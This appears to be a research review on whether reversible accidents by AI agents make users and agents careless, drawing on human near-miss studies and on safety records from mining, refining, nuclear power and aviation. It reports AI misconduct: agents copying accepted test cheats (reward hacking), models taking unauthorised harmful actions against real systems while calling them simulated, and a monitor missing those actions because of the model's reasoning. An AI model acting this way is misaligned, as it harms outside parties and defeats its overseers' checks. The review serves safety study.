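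This experiment tests a slightly different worry from the one about repaired accidents. The agents applied an instruction too widely, rather than breaking something and seeing someone restore it. But users are most likely to give that instruction where they expect to be able to undo mistakes, so software that allows undoing could lead to these same notes. The near-zero rates without notes suggest that these models normally check before a serious action, and that something in the context led them not to.

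Learned cheating also carries over, at least between programming problems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which the agent could pass only by breaking the rules. Some agents first saw a teammate's cheating solution that the system had marked as accepted. When those agents then got a new problem and saw no teammate's work, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no teammate's work on the first problem.

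The habit was easily lost. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread widely on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second. Nobody had marked the cheats as accepted in those networks, which may explain the difference. Notes did far more harm in Liang and colleagues' study, perhaps because the user had stated a preference that the agent could write down as a rule.

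Vaid also found that copying fell only from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had later reversed the acceptance of a cheat. The agents had already seen a method that worked. Restoring a database after an agent's shortcut might similarly leave the shortcut in the agent's memory, although the study did not test this. Every task was a programming problem, so the carry-over between tasks is weak evidence of how agents would handle invoices. Copying also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

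### When the systems turned out to be real

The money in these experiments was imaginary, and an agent that suspected this had less reason to be careful. An accidental comparison came in 2026, when several models reached real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be closed off. Testers discard a simulation afterwards, so nothing a model does inside it is permanent. A model's response to signs that its surroundings are real is therefore indirect evidence of how it responds to permanence.

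In September Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real systems while repeatedly describing them as simulated. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the surrounding task, and they judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system. While working on its task during the incident, the model had clearly said that the system was real after only 1% of its actions.

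Anthropic also replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan, and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that it was connected to the public internet stopped it from using its original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of those replays.

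This is evidence against the hope that agents will become careful by themselves when the consequences are permanent. Mythos 5 changed what it said in response to the evidence, but not what it did. Reminders also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when a message restating the limits of the task was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading the message.

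Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. The model engaged the target in about two-thirds of replays, and further evidence that the company was real did not change this. A notice on the system prohibiting access cut the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero. For this model, being told that it was not authorised mattered much more than evidence that the consequences were real.

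The same faulty reasoning can also weaken the barriers. An Anthropic monitor that reviews a model's reasoning and actions after the fact flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning described a simulation and the monitor therefore classified the actions as causing no real harm. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half. An agent's mistaken belief can therefore raise both the attempt rate and the success rate, so treating the two as independent would underestimate the danger.

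Google's Gemini reportedly behaved better. It got into the systems of three real companies during a May 2026 test run by the same outside evaluator, Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real. *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports Google's view that this was "mistaken identity" and that the model acted appropriately.

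If so, at least one model became careful when it recognised that the stakes were real. But the evidence comes from Google, which has published nothing like Anthropic's replays. Anthropic's first account was also milder than its later one. In July the company said that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that its models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

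A single good decision can also be luck. An internal research model in one of Anthropic's incidents stopped when it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed away only about 5% of the time. Gemini's three stops are better evidence than one, but a model with a 37% chance of stopping each time would still stop all three times in 5% of cases. Gemini also stopped after it had gained access. Stopping then limits the damage from an intrusion, but an agent that checks the recipient after sending a payment can't prevent the mistake.

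These incidents happened in tests where the models were asked to attack something and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. The incidents may be weak evidence of how an agent that files expenses would behave. The wrong statement about internet access may also have misled the models, but it can't explain all such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even though testers had deliberately given it internet access.

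### Whether resettable training teaches carelessness

The tianpan.co post conjectured that models learn to rely on an undo button because their training environments reset after every episode. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that its models may therefore lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. An agent with this habit could be careless with a payment because it believed the payment wasn't real, even if it knew that real payments couldn't be undone.

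Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour in training on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. This happened in about 0.025% of training episodes. In one, the model had no payment card of its own, so it bought a ticket with a colleague's card and reasoned that this was acceptable in a sandbox. It was right about the sandbox, but such reasoning is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell a sandbox from a real environment.

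The evidence that training encouraged the habit is weak. In the group of tasks where it was most common, its frequency fell from about 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. We would expect it to rise if these environments had rewarded it. But the decline doesn't rule out resettable training as a cause, because no version of Mythos 5 was trained without resets for comparison. The habit could have become less common during training and still ended up more common than in a model that had learned from lasting consequences.

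Anthropic suspects that another cause of the attempts to leave the sandbox was that some training tasks rewarded cheating. It had trained a version of Opus 4.8 on such tasks for an earlier study. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. If flawed rewards are the main problem, developers should fix the tasks, and making mistakes permanent in training would add little.

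Training can reduce the bad reasoning. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained it further on exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks in which the only rewarded response was to accept failure. In later tests, this copy's median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a scale from 1 to 10 (most biased), compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did better than Mythos 5 in the repeated security exercise, but they still took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs.

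Those remaining failures are hard to interpret because the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly concluding that their surroundings were fake. Simulated tests may therefore exaggerate how often these models would do harm in real use. They can also understate it, if a model recognises a test and behaves unusually well. Mythos 5's real incident makes the reassuring interpretation harder to accept, because the model concluded that its surroundings were fake and was wrong.

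A direct test of the conjecture would continue training two copies of a partly trained model on the same tasks. One copy's environment would reset after every episode. The other's would not, so a deleted file would stay deleted and a wasted budget would stay wasted in later episodes. Researchers would then compare the copies on matched coding and payment tasks, with and without a way to undo each action. If the copy trained with resets made more unchecked payments, that would support the conjecture. If it was careless only where it could undo the result, it would have learned where risks are acceptable, and its accidents in software would be weak evidence of how it handles payments.

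## Studies of human judgement: how people read accidents that ended well

The claim that repaired accidents mislead people assumes that someone who sees an agent delete a database and an engineer restore it will trust the agent more than the deletion justifies. Nobody seems to have tested exactly that situation, but since the 1980s psychologists have studied how people judge decisions once they know the outcome, and how they react to disasters averted by luck.

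### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but would otherwise relieve a man's pain and add about five years to his life. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70, an effect called outcome bias. The last eight students were asked whether results should count, and the seven who said no showed the bias too.

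*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77. Most participants thought the result should count. Even the 44 who said it shouldn't showed a gap of 0.64, though an estimate from so few people is imprecise.

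Neither of these experiments included a group that heard no result, so we can't tell from them whether success makes a decision look better or failure makes it look worse. The worry about repaired accidents depends on success making a decision look better. Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments helps because it measured trust before and after people knew the results. It is also the closest to delegating work to an agent.

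In that experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20, and a black card would win them nothing. The students said how much they would pay, or would need to be paid, to let the classmate make the next two choices as well. They answered once knowing nothing about the classmate's choices, and again after reading that the classmate had won twice or lost twice.

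| What the student read | More willing to let the classmate choose | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 18 | 1 | 37 |
| Two losses | 5 | 20 | 30 |

So students trusted a classmate somewhat more after good luck, although most didn't change their answers. In about half of the cases, the losing classmate had made the better decisions. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. The losing classmate switched decks after drawing a black card from the unknown deck, which was a good reason to switch, while the winning classmate switched after drawing a red card, which was a reason to stay. The students still became more willing to trust the winner and less willing to trust the loser.

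Baron and Hershey accept that a result can be fair evidence of good judgement if we don't know what the decision maker knew. A restored database might suggest that the agent had checked for a backup and taken a sensible risk. But users can often read a log of what the agent did. If the log shows that the agent never looked for a backup, the recovery is no evidence of good judgement.

Companies that review accidents could therefore have reviewers rate the agent's decision from its log before learning whether the data was recovered. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which people showed less outcome bias after the researchers drew attention to the decision maker's intentions. An agent's "intentions" are harder to establish than a person's, but companies can easily control when reviewers learn the outcome.

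### When a near miss passes for a success

A deletion followed by a full recovery is neither a clean success nor a failure, and we can't tell from outcome bias alone which one people will take it for. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one who failed. Experience of space missions evidently didn't prevent this.

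Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants operated a simulated rover whose wheels could be damaged. Everyone received the same data on failures, but the group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses made riskier choices.

Dillon and Tinsley considered whether the riskier group had reasonably taken surviving a hazard as evidence that it was less dangerous than it seemed, but their analysis suggests that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, giving managers accurate figures on how often agents delete things may not make them more careful.

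Similar effects appear with natural disasters. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who had read about a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance, including people with a particular interest in risk. A later hurricane experiment, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), found that people who heard about an earlier near miss that did no damage took fewer precautions than people who heard nothing or who heard about a near miss with obvious damage. The harmless near miss had made them more optimistic in general, but had not changed their appetite for risk.

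Evidence from outside the laboratory is less consistent. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes research on two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina evacuated for the first, Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, suggests the opposite effect. Of the 106 students who had had a close call in the past year, between 78% and 91% reported a higher perception of risk, depending on the hazard. The close calls may not have caused this, since these students may have worked on more dangerous farms. But a close call with a bull is frightening, unlike reading a paragraph about a rover, and a founder who spends a weekend not knowing whether the company's data still exists is probably more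 like the farm student.

### "The backups worked" and "we nearly lost everything"

Dillon explains the mixed results by how people interpret a near miss. People who see a disaster they avoided (a "resilient" near miss) take less care afterwards, while people who see a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss) take more. People can often see the same event either way. Dillon and her co-workers have found this pattern among people with different levels of expertise, in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

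A restored database can be described as a recovery or as a near miss. An engineer who reports that "the backups worked" gives managers a reason to leave the agent's access as it was or extend it, but if the engineer reports that "we nearly lost everything", the managers are more likely to take away the agent's password for the live system. Both reports can be accurate, because the first is about the recovery rate *r* and the second is about how often the agent does harm.

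A company can take both into account with simple arithmetic. Suppose it expects an agent to delete something important once every five years and, having never tested its backups, thinks there is an even chance of recovery. It therefore expects a permanent loss about once every ten years. In the first year, the agent deletes the database and the backup works. On ordinary statistical assumptions, the company should now expect a deletion every three years, with a two-in-three chance of recovery.[^] That means a permanent loss about once every nine years, so its overall risk has hardly changed.

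If monthly tests had already shown that the backups nearly always work, the company would learn almost nothing from the recovery. It would still learn something from the deletion, and the expected number of permanent losses would rise by about two-thirds. A successful recovery is therefore most reassuring to a company that had no good reason to expect one.

The people who publicised the best-known deletions emphasised the danger. The founder of PocketOS attacked his hosting company in public, and the law professor who recovered his lecture notes told the story as a warning. But people who thought "the backups worked" had no reason to post anything, so public reactions can't show how common complacency is. The parties also have an interest in how an incident is described, since a hosting company would rather talk about the recovery and an angry customer about the danger. A report would be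 more useful to outsiders if it also listed what would have been left without the recovery.

### From Challenger to AI agents

The near-miss experiments mostly concern single decisions. Diane Vaughan's "normalization of deviance", the term that Rehberger borrowed, describes how an organisation's standards can slip over years. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven crew members died. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts that NASA officials had repeatedly approved flights despite a known problem with the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. In Vaughan's account, each shuttle that came back safely with damaged seals made the damage look more acceptable, until the people in charge regarded it as normal, without anyone having to decide to be reckless.

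Tinsley argues that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses from which organisations could have learned. She blames poor leadership for some of these failures to learn and basic psychology for others. Her claim about near misses covers only those that preceded disasters, so it doesn't show how many were not followed by one.

When Rehberger applied the term to AI companies in December 2025, he was mainly concerned about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads. Willison, a programmer who has long written about the problem, asked whether anyone would care about it before it caused serious economic harm.

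In *Fragments* (August 2026), the software developer Martin Fowler applied the idea to agents that had broken into outside systems, noting that no big disaster has happened yet and asking when AI's "Challenger-moment" will come. But the theory fits poorly with one detail in his account, that the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, where it found three more incidents. A company that had come to see break-ins as normal would have had little reason to look. The incidents are better evidence that developers' controls were weak beforehand than that the developers had stopped worrying.

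Rehberger's argument about unearned trust concerns security, and it does not automatically extend to rollback. A year without a successful attack may only mean that no capable attacker tried. But when an agent deletes a database and the team restores it, the failure is visible and the recovery has been tested in practice at least once. A team that keeps good snapshots and lets its agent edit freely may also be following its own rules, in which case there is no deviance to normalise.

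The theory fits better when a company has a rule and stops enforcing it. For example, a company might forbid agents to hold passwords for live systems, then find that an agent has used one to delete a live database. If the company restores the data but leaves the password where it was, it has done much the same as NASA did with the seals. The rise in auto-approval among experienced Claude Code users could be an early stage of this, or it could be sensible learning about a tool that rarely does harm.

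### When vivid accidents exaggerate the danger

People can also overreact. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. People easily remember an agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds and then wrote a confession, but not the ordinary edits that agents made that day, and usually not the later news that the data was recovered.

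News reports can make accidents seem much more common than they are. If 30 accidental deletions by AI agents made the news in one month, they would seem widespread. But if agents took a billion actions that month, and a hundred deletions went unreported for each one in the news, only about one action in 330,000 would have been an accidental deletion. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the agents were doing, but few readers would guess it was that low.

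Fowler raises a related problem, dread risk, the tendency to fear hazards that seem catastrophic and beyond our control more than their probability justifies. He grew up expecting a nuclear war and says that the fear now "seems quaint". He may be right, but this judgement could itself reflect outcome bias, since the world could have run a high risk of nuclear war and been lucky.

A company that overreacts to a story about a deletion by banning agents may go back to a manual process in which people make more mistakes. Vivid stories can also draw attention to the wrong hazard. A manager who reads mostly about deletions could worry too much about agents in general and still spend too little on preventing leaks, which are much harder to undo.

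The two errors probably affect different people. People who know agents only from the news hear mostly about disasters, while people who use one every day see thousands of actions go well. People who learn about a risk from experience tend to give rare bad outcomes too little weight. Warnings may not correct this, since people who have already taken a risk safely sometimes keep taking it after a clear warning. We can't expect the two errors to cancel out, because the daily users are the ones who decide what their agents may do.

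### Whether undo makes people careless

There appear to be no published experiments on whether an undo feature makes users of coding agents less careful, or on whether people who come to trust an agent with coding then trust it more with other work. The argument that repaired accidents mislead agents' users therefore rests on analogy with studies involving surgeons, rovers and hurricanes.

Being able to undo mistakes probably makes people less careful, and some loss of care would be reasonable. Suppose checking an edit takes 30 seconds, one edit in 200 is harmful, and undoing a harmful edit takes ten minutes. Skipping the check then saves 30 seconds per edit and loses an average of three, so the user is right to skip it. But if the user keeps this habit when the same agent makes payments with the same error rate, and each wrong payment loses $2,000, skipping the check costs an average of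 $10 per payment.

An experiment could measure whether an undo button makes people less careful, and whether they stay less careful when mistakes can't be undone. Researchers could give two groups of programmers the same agent, plant the same harmful edits in its work, and give only one group a one-click restore button. Both groups would then supervise the agent while it paid invoices, with no way to reverse the payments. If the group with the button missed more harmful edits but caught just as many wrong payments, its members would have adjusted their care to the stakes. If they also missed more wrong payments, they would have carried their reduced care over to the new task.

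The existing research offers only hints about which result to expect. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students predicted a physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. A good result raised the prediction by 3.4 points, even though the physician did not perform the operation and the analysis left out students who thought that results should count. Aiyer and colleagues also cite a study in which investment results affected people's trust in a financial agent, although they were determined by chance alone. So people do draw conclusions about a decision maker's general ability from lucky or unlucky results. But the students predicted only how well the physician would make medical decisions, and nobody asked whether they would trust the same physician with a different kind of task, such as managing their savings.

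## Other industries: whether small accidents have predicted large ones

Safety specialists have argued since 1931 about whether small accidents predict large ones. They have decades of records from mines, refineries, reactors and airlines, where nobody can undo the worst outcomes. Those records are the closest thing we have to a test of whether a rise in small accidents gives early warning of large ones.

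### Heinrich's ratio

The argument began with Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many have taken it to mean that a company that halves its small accidents will also halve its large ones.

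Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, review the criticism of this idea. Heinrich's original data are not available, so nobody can confirm or refute the ratio, and his categories are too vague for others to repeat the count. One critic argues that deaths and severe injuries often come without warning from smaller accidents. Researchers found no fixed ratio in healthcare, although several studies of other workplaces found proportional ratios.

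The counts now attributed to Heinrich don't help confirm the ratio, because someone may have calculated them from it. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* gives them as 1,666 major injuries and 48,334 minor ones among 550,000 accidents. The injuries add up to exactly 50,000, which leaves 500,000 accidents without injury, and 1,666 is one-thirtieth of 50,000, rounded down.

The foundry paper also shows how much people will infer from Heinrich's ratio. Official records listed one sand-casting explosion in China since 2001. The paper assumes that 29 minor-injury accidents and 300 harmless ones lay behind it, and puts the frequency of explosions at 1.25 per 1,000 foundries a year. That figure matches 330 accidents across 24,000 foundries over 11 years. If the paper calculated it that way, all but one of those accidents came from the ratio rather than the records.

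### Deaths in American mines

Yorio and Moore tested the triangle on reports that US mines must file by law. They covered 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012, and checked whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. The reports include near misses, which are serious events that hurt nobody, such as a roof fall or a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

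Taken alone, every kind of accident predicted deaths. Each additional near miss raised the odds of a death the following year by 8%, and each permanently disabling injury multiplied them by 6.6. But large mines have more accidents of every kind and more deaths. Doubling the hours worked at a mine raised the odds of a death by about 70%. The last column of the table shows how well each kind of accident predicted deaths after Yorio and Moore allowed for hours worked and the other kinds of accident. The rates are per 200,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people.

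| Event | Rate at mines with no death the next year | Rate at mines with a death the next year | Increase in the odds of a death per extra event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 0.18 | 1.21 | 2% |
| Injury without lost or restricted days | 0.87 | 1.44 | No clear effect |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.70 | 3.62 | No clear effect |
| Permanently disabling injury | 0.03 | 0.05 | 37% |

So near misses predicted deaths, but two much more common kinds of injury did not. Near misses were almost seven times as frequent at mines that had a death the next year, while the injury rates were at most about twice as high. As one explanation, Yorio and Moore speculate that the near misses had more causes in common with deaths than the injuries did. About three-quarters of the near misses were falls of rock from a roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone standing in the wrong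 place.

Another explanation is that roof falls happen underground. Nearly half of the mines in the study were sand and gravel operations, and the analysis did not account for the type of mine. Roof falls may therefore predict deaths partly because they show which mines are underground, and those mines may be more dangerous for other reasons too. An insurer could still use the figures to set premiums, but a manager hoping to save lives by preventing small roof falls would need to know whether the falls and the deaths share a cause.

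The results also count against a fixed ratio. About 25 near misses raised the odds of a death as much as one disabling injury before the adjustments, and about 16 did afterwards. (Yorio and Moore put the first figure at 83, apparently because they added the 8% increases instead of compounding them.) The results also depended on how they sorted injuries. After allowing for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year compared with mines that lost none. Mines that lost between 1 and 16 days were no different from mines that lost none. Yorio and Moore conclude that reducing small accidents should reduce deaths by "an unknown proportion".

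National figures also suggest that minor injuries and deaths don't always rise and fall together. According to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*, US employers recorded 8.5 injuries per 200,000 hours in 1993 and 3.0 in 2016, yet 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years. The comparison is uneven because the injury figures are rates and the death figure is a count. But anyone who used the injury rate to forecast deaths would have expected a much larger improvement.

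### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Sixteen minutes before the explosions, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Pressure valves opened, and liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off safely.

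BP had been recording fewer injuries before the accident. Afterwards, it set up an outside review of its five US refineries, chaired by the former secretary of state James Baker. The Baker Panel, formally the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety hazards, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety hazards, such as leaks, excess pressure and corrosion, can release dangerous materials or energy and kill many people at once. The panel found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" its improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable, which gave it a "false sense of confidence".

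The panel's finding is about what BP's managers believed, because it was not asked to find the cause of the explosion. The Chemical Safety Board did investigate the cause and reached a similar view. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) reports the Board's conclusion that most attention went to the injury rate while the management of process hazards was seriously deficient. The injury rate was also not a good measure of how often people were badly hurt, since 23 people had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years.

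Other small accidents gave a much better warning. The Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007) lists eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004 in the same system that released the liquid in 2005, only three of which the refinery investigated.

The mines and the refinery both suggest that small accidents predict large ones when the two share a cause. We can learn a great deal about whether a tower will overflow from a release from the stack that happens not to catch fire, but nothing from a worker tripping on a step. Counting both kinds of accident in one total can hide a growing danger. If a refinery had 99 falls and one release in one year, then 40 falls and three releases in the next, it could report 57% fewer accidents even though releases, the dangerous kind, had tripled.

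The rule is easier to apply after a disaster than before one, because by then people know which cause to look for. Researchers disagree about how often small and large accidents share causes. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found different causes for accidents of different severity and another that found the same causes. The second study included a test on British railways.

### How the US nuclear regulator scores a near miss

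We can't tell how close an event came to disaster just from knowing that it shares a cause with one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to estimate how close such events came. In 1978 an expert review recommended analysing them, and the Commission set up the programme after a reactor core was badly damaged in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

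The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Plant operators must report certain events by law. In recent years, 100 to 200 of these reports a year have gone through a full initial review, which rules out about 85% of all reports. For events that need a detailed analysis, an analyst takes a computer model of that plant, marks as failed whatever failed during the event, and calculates the probability that enough of the remaining safeguards would also have failed for the core to be damaged. The analyst then considers whether the crew could have repaired something or found another way to cool the reactor.

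The method also covers faults found before the broken equipment was needed. The score is then the increase in the probability of core damage over the time the equipment was out of order. Overlapping equipment outages are scored together. Suppose a backup generator fails its monthly test, and engineers find that it would not have worked at any time since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was down for maintenance for five days of that month, the score takes into account that the plant had neither generator for those five days.

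The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives three thresholds.

| Probability of core damage, or increase in it | Label |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which goes into reports to Congress |

The lowest threshold can be higher at some plants for events that begin with something like a reactor shutdown. This excludes routine shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked.

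The most recent significant precursor on the Commission's list dates from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant had cracked nozzles and damage to the lid of its reactor vessel. Debris could also have clogged its emergency cooling system, and some of its pumps might have failed. No accident happened, but the Commission put the chance of core damage from these faults together at 6 in 1,000. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the Commission later estimated a much higher chance, 39%, for a fire like the one at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Workers saved the reactor in that fire with improvised repairs, so a record of outcomes would list it as a success.

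The accuracy of the scores depends on the models used to calculate them. No US power reactor has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island, so nobody can check whether events scored at 1 in 1,000 lead to core damage one time in 1,000. The scores are more reliable for ranking events than as exact probabilities.

### Scoring a deleted database

The same method works for a deleted database. Say an agent has wiped a company's live database, which can still be recovered from a snapshot or a copy held elsewhere, and each of these fails one time in ten. The agent's attempt and the failure of the permissions to stop it have already happened, so the analyst treats both as certain and estimates only the chance that recovery fails. If the snapshot and the copy fail independently, the chance of permanent loss is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they always fail together, for example because they depend on the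 same account and the agent has its password, the second adds no protection and the chance is 10%.

Real cases will often fall in between. If a tenth of each route's failures come from a shared fault and the rest are independent, the chance of permanent loss is about 1.8%, nearly double what a company would get by multiplying the two failure rates together.

In the earlier notation, the score estimates 1 − *r* for a single event, whatever its outcome. This helps when permanent losses are too rare to count. If a hundred companies each have a deletion that scores 1%, we should expect one permanent loss among them, but there is a 37% chance that all hundred recover their data. The recovery rate estimated from outcomes alone would then be 100%, while the estimate from the scores would still be 99%.

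PocketOS would have scored much higher than 1%, because a full recovery depended on whether its host could and would help. If an analyst had given that an even chance, the score would have been 50%. PocketOS did recover fully, but that would not lower the score, because it describes the company's position before anyone knew the outcome.

A broken backup would count as a precursor even if no agent deleted anything. For example, a company might expect one serious deletion a year, and its snapshots might silently stop working for a month, raising the chance that a deletion is permanent from 1% to 10%. That month would add about 0.75 percentage points to the chance of a permanent loss. Incident reports would not include it, because nothing visible happened.

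The failure rates are hard to find. The Commission has refined its models of individual plants over decades, but many companies have never tried restoring their own data. By the rule of three, a company would need about 30 successful test restores in a row to be 95% confident that a route fails no more than one time in ten. It would need about 300 tests in a row in which at least one route worked to show directly, without assuming independence, that both fail together no more than 1% of the time. Core damage is also a single, well-defined outcome, whereas losing a database could mean losing a hobby website or a hospital's records, so a company would have to set its own thresholds according to what it stands to lose.

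### Which near misses airlines learned from

Small accidents can help prevent large ones only if somebody acts on them. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) compared each US airline with its own record over time between 1990 and 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents, whether their own or other airlines'. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

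Madsen told The Daily Universe (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016) that airlines give near misses more attention than any other industry does, but that the ones they consider benign "might be slipping through the cracks". He added that airlines focused more on the kinds of risk that had caused accidents before than on those that might cause the next one.

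If companies that use agents behave like airlines, they will learn from a deletion that nearly closed the business but not from one that an engineer quickly reversed. The second kind is probably far more common, so companies would miss most of the available lessons. The airline study can't establish exactly why only the obvious near misses led to improvement. They may also have been easier to fix, or may have drawn more pressure from regulators.

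### Why NASA's reports cannot give accident rates

Airlines learn about near misses partly through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces the system's origin to October 1974, when a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA flight 514 that December. United shared what it had learned only within the company. The system began in 1976 so that such warnings would reach everyone.

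Anyone involved in a flight can report a problem to NASA in confidence. In return, the FAA won't fine them or suspend their licence for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days, have had no violation in the previous five years and meet a few other conditions. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023.

However, the FAA advises against using the reports to work out trends or how common different problems are. Nobody investigates most of them, so they record only what people believe they saw. Even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. Many people never report at all, because they don't know about the system, have little reason to use it or think the event was too minor. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, under 20% of submitted reports reach the database.

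Trends in the total number of reports can be misleading. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and more than 8,800 a month by 2023, yet Madsen and colleagues describe airline safety as having reached unprecedented levels. Treating this 22-fold rise as a leading indicator would have led to a false forecast of many more crashes. Reports also fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, but flying did not become that much safer.

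NASA also tried to measure incident rates directly by surveying more than 29,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004. Analysts have good reason to want such rates. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that they study minor incidents in the hope of detecting changes in safety sooner than accidents would reveal them. The researchers chose whom to ask, which should have avoided the main weakness of voluntary reports. But Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, reports that the National Research Council found flaws in the survey's design and advised against using it for rates or trends.

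The voluntary reports are still useful for finding individual hazards. In 2023, for example, a report led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon. It arranged to correct the charts within months, without needing to know how many pilots had turned the wrong way. Kumar and colleagues proposed a similar use for their registry of AI incidents.

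### What carries over to AI agents

These industries' methods apply to agents better than their numbers do. Nothing in these records supports applying a ratio like Heinrich's to agents, but companies can sort their agents' accidents by cause and score each one by what was left to prevent permanent loss. They can also calculate accident rates from their agents' logs, whereas NASA can't calculate them from voluntary reports. Companies could share the lessons through a system like NASA's, especially if it also protected engineers who admitted mistakes.

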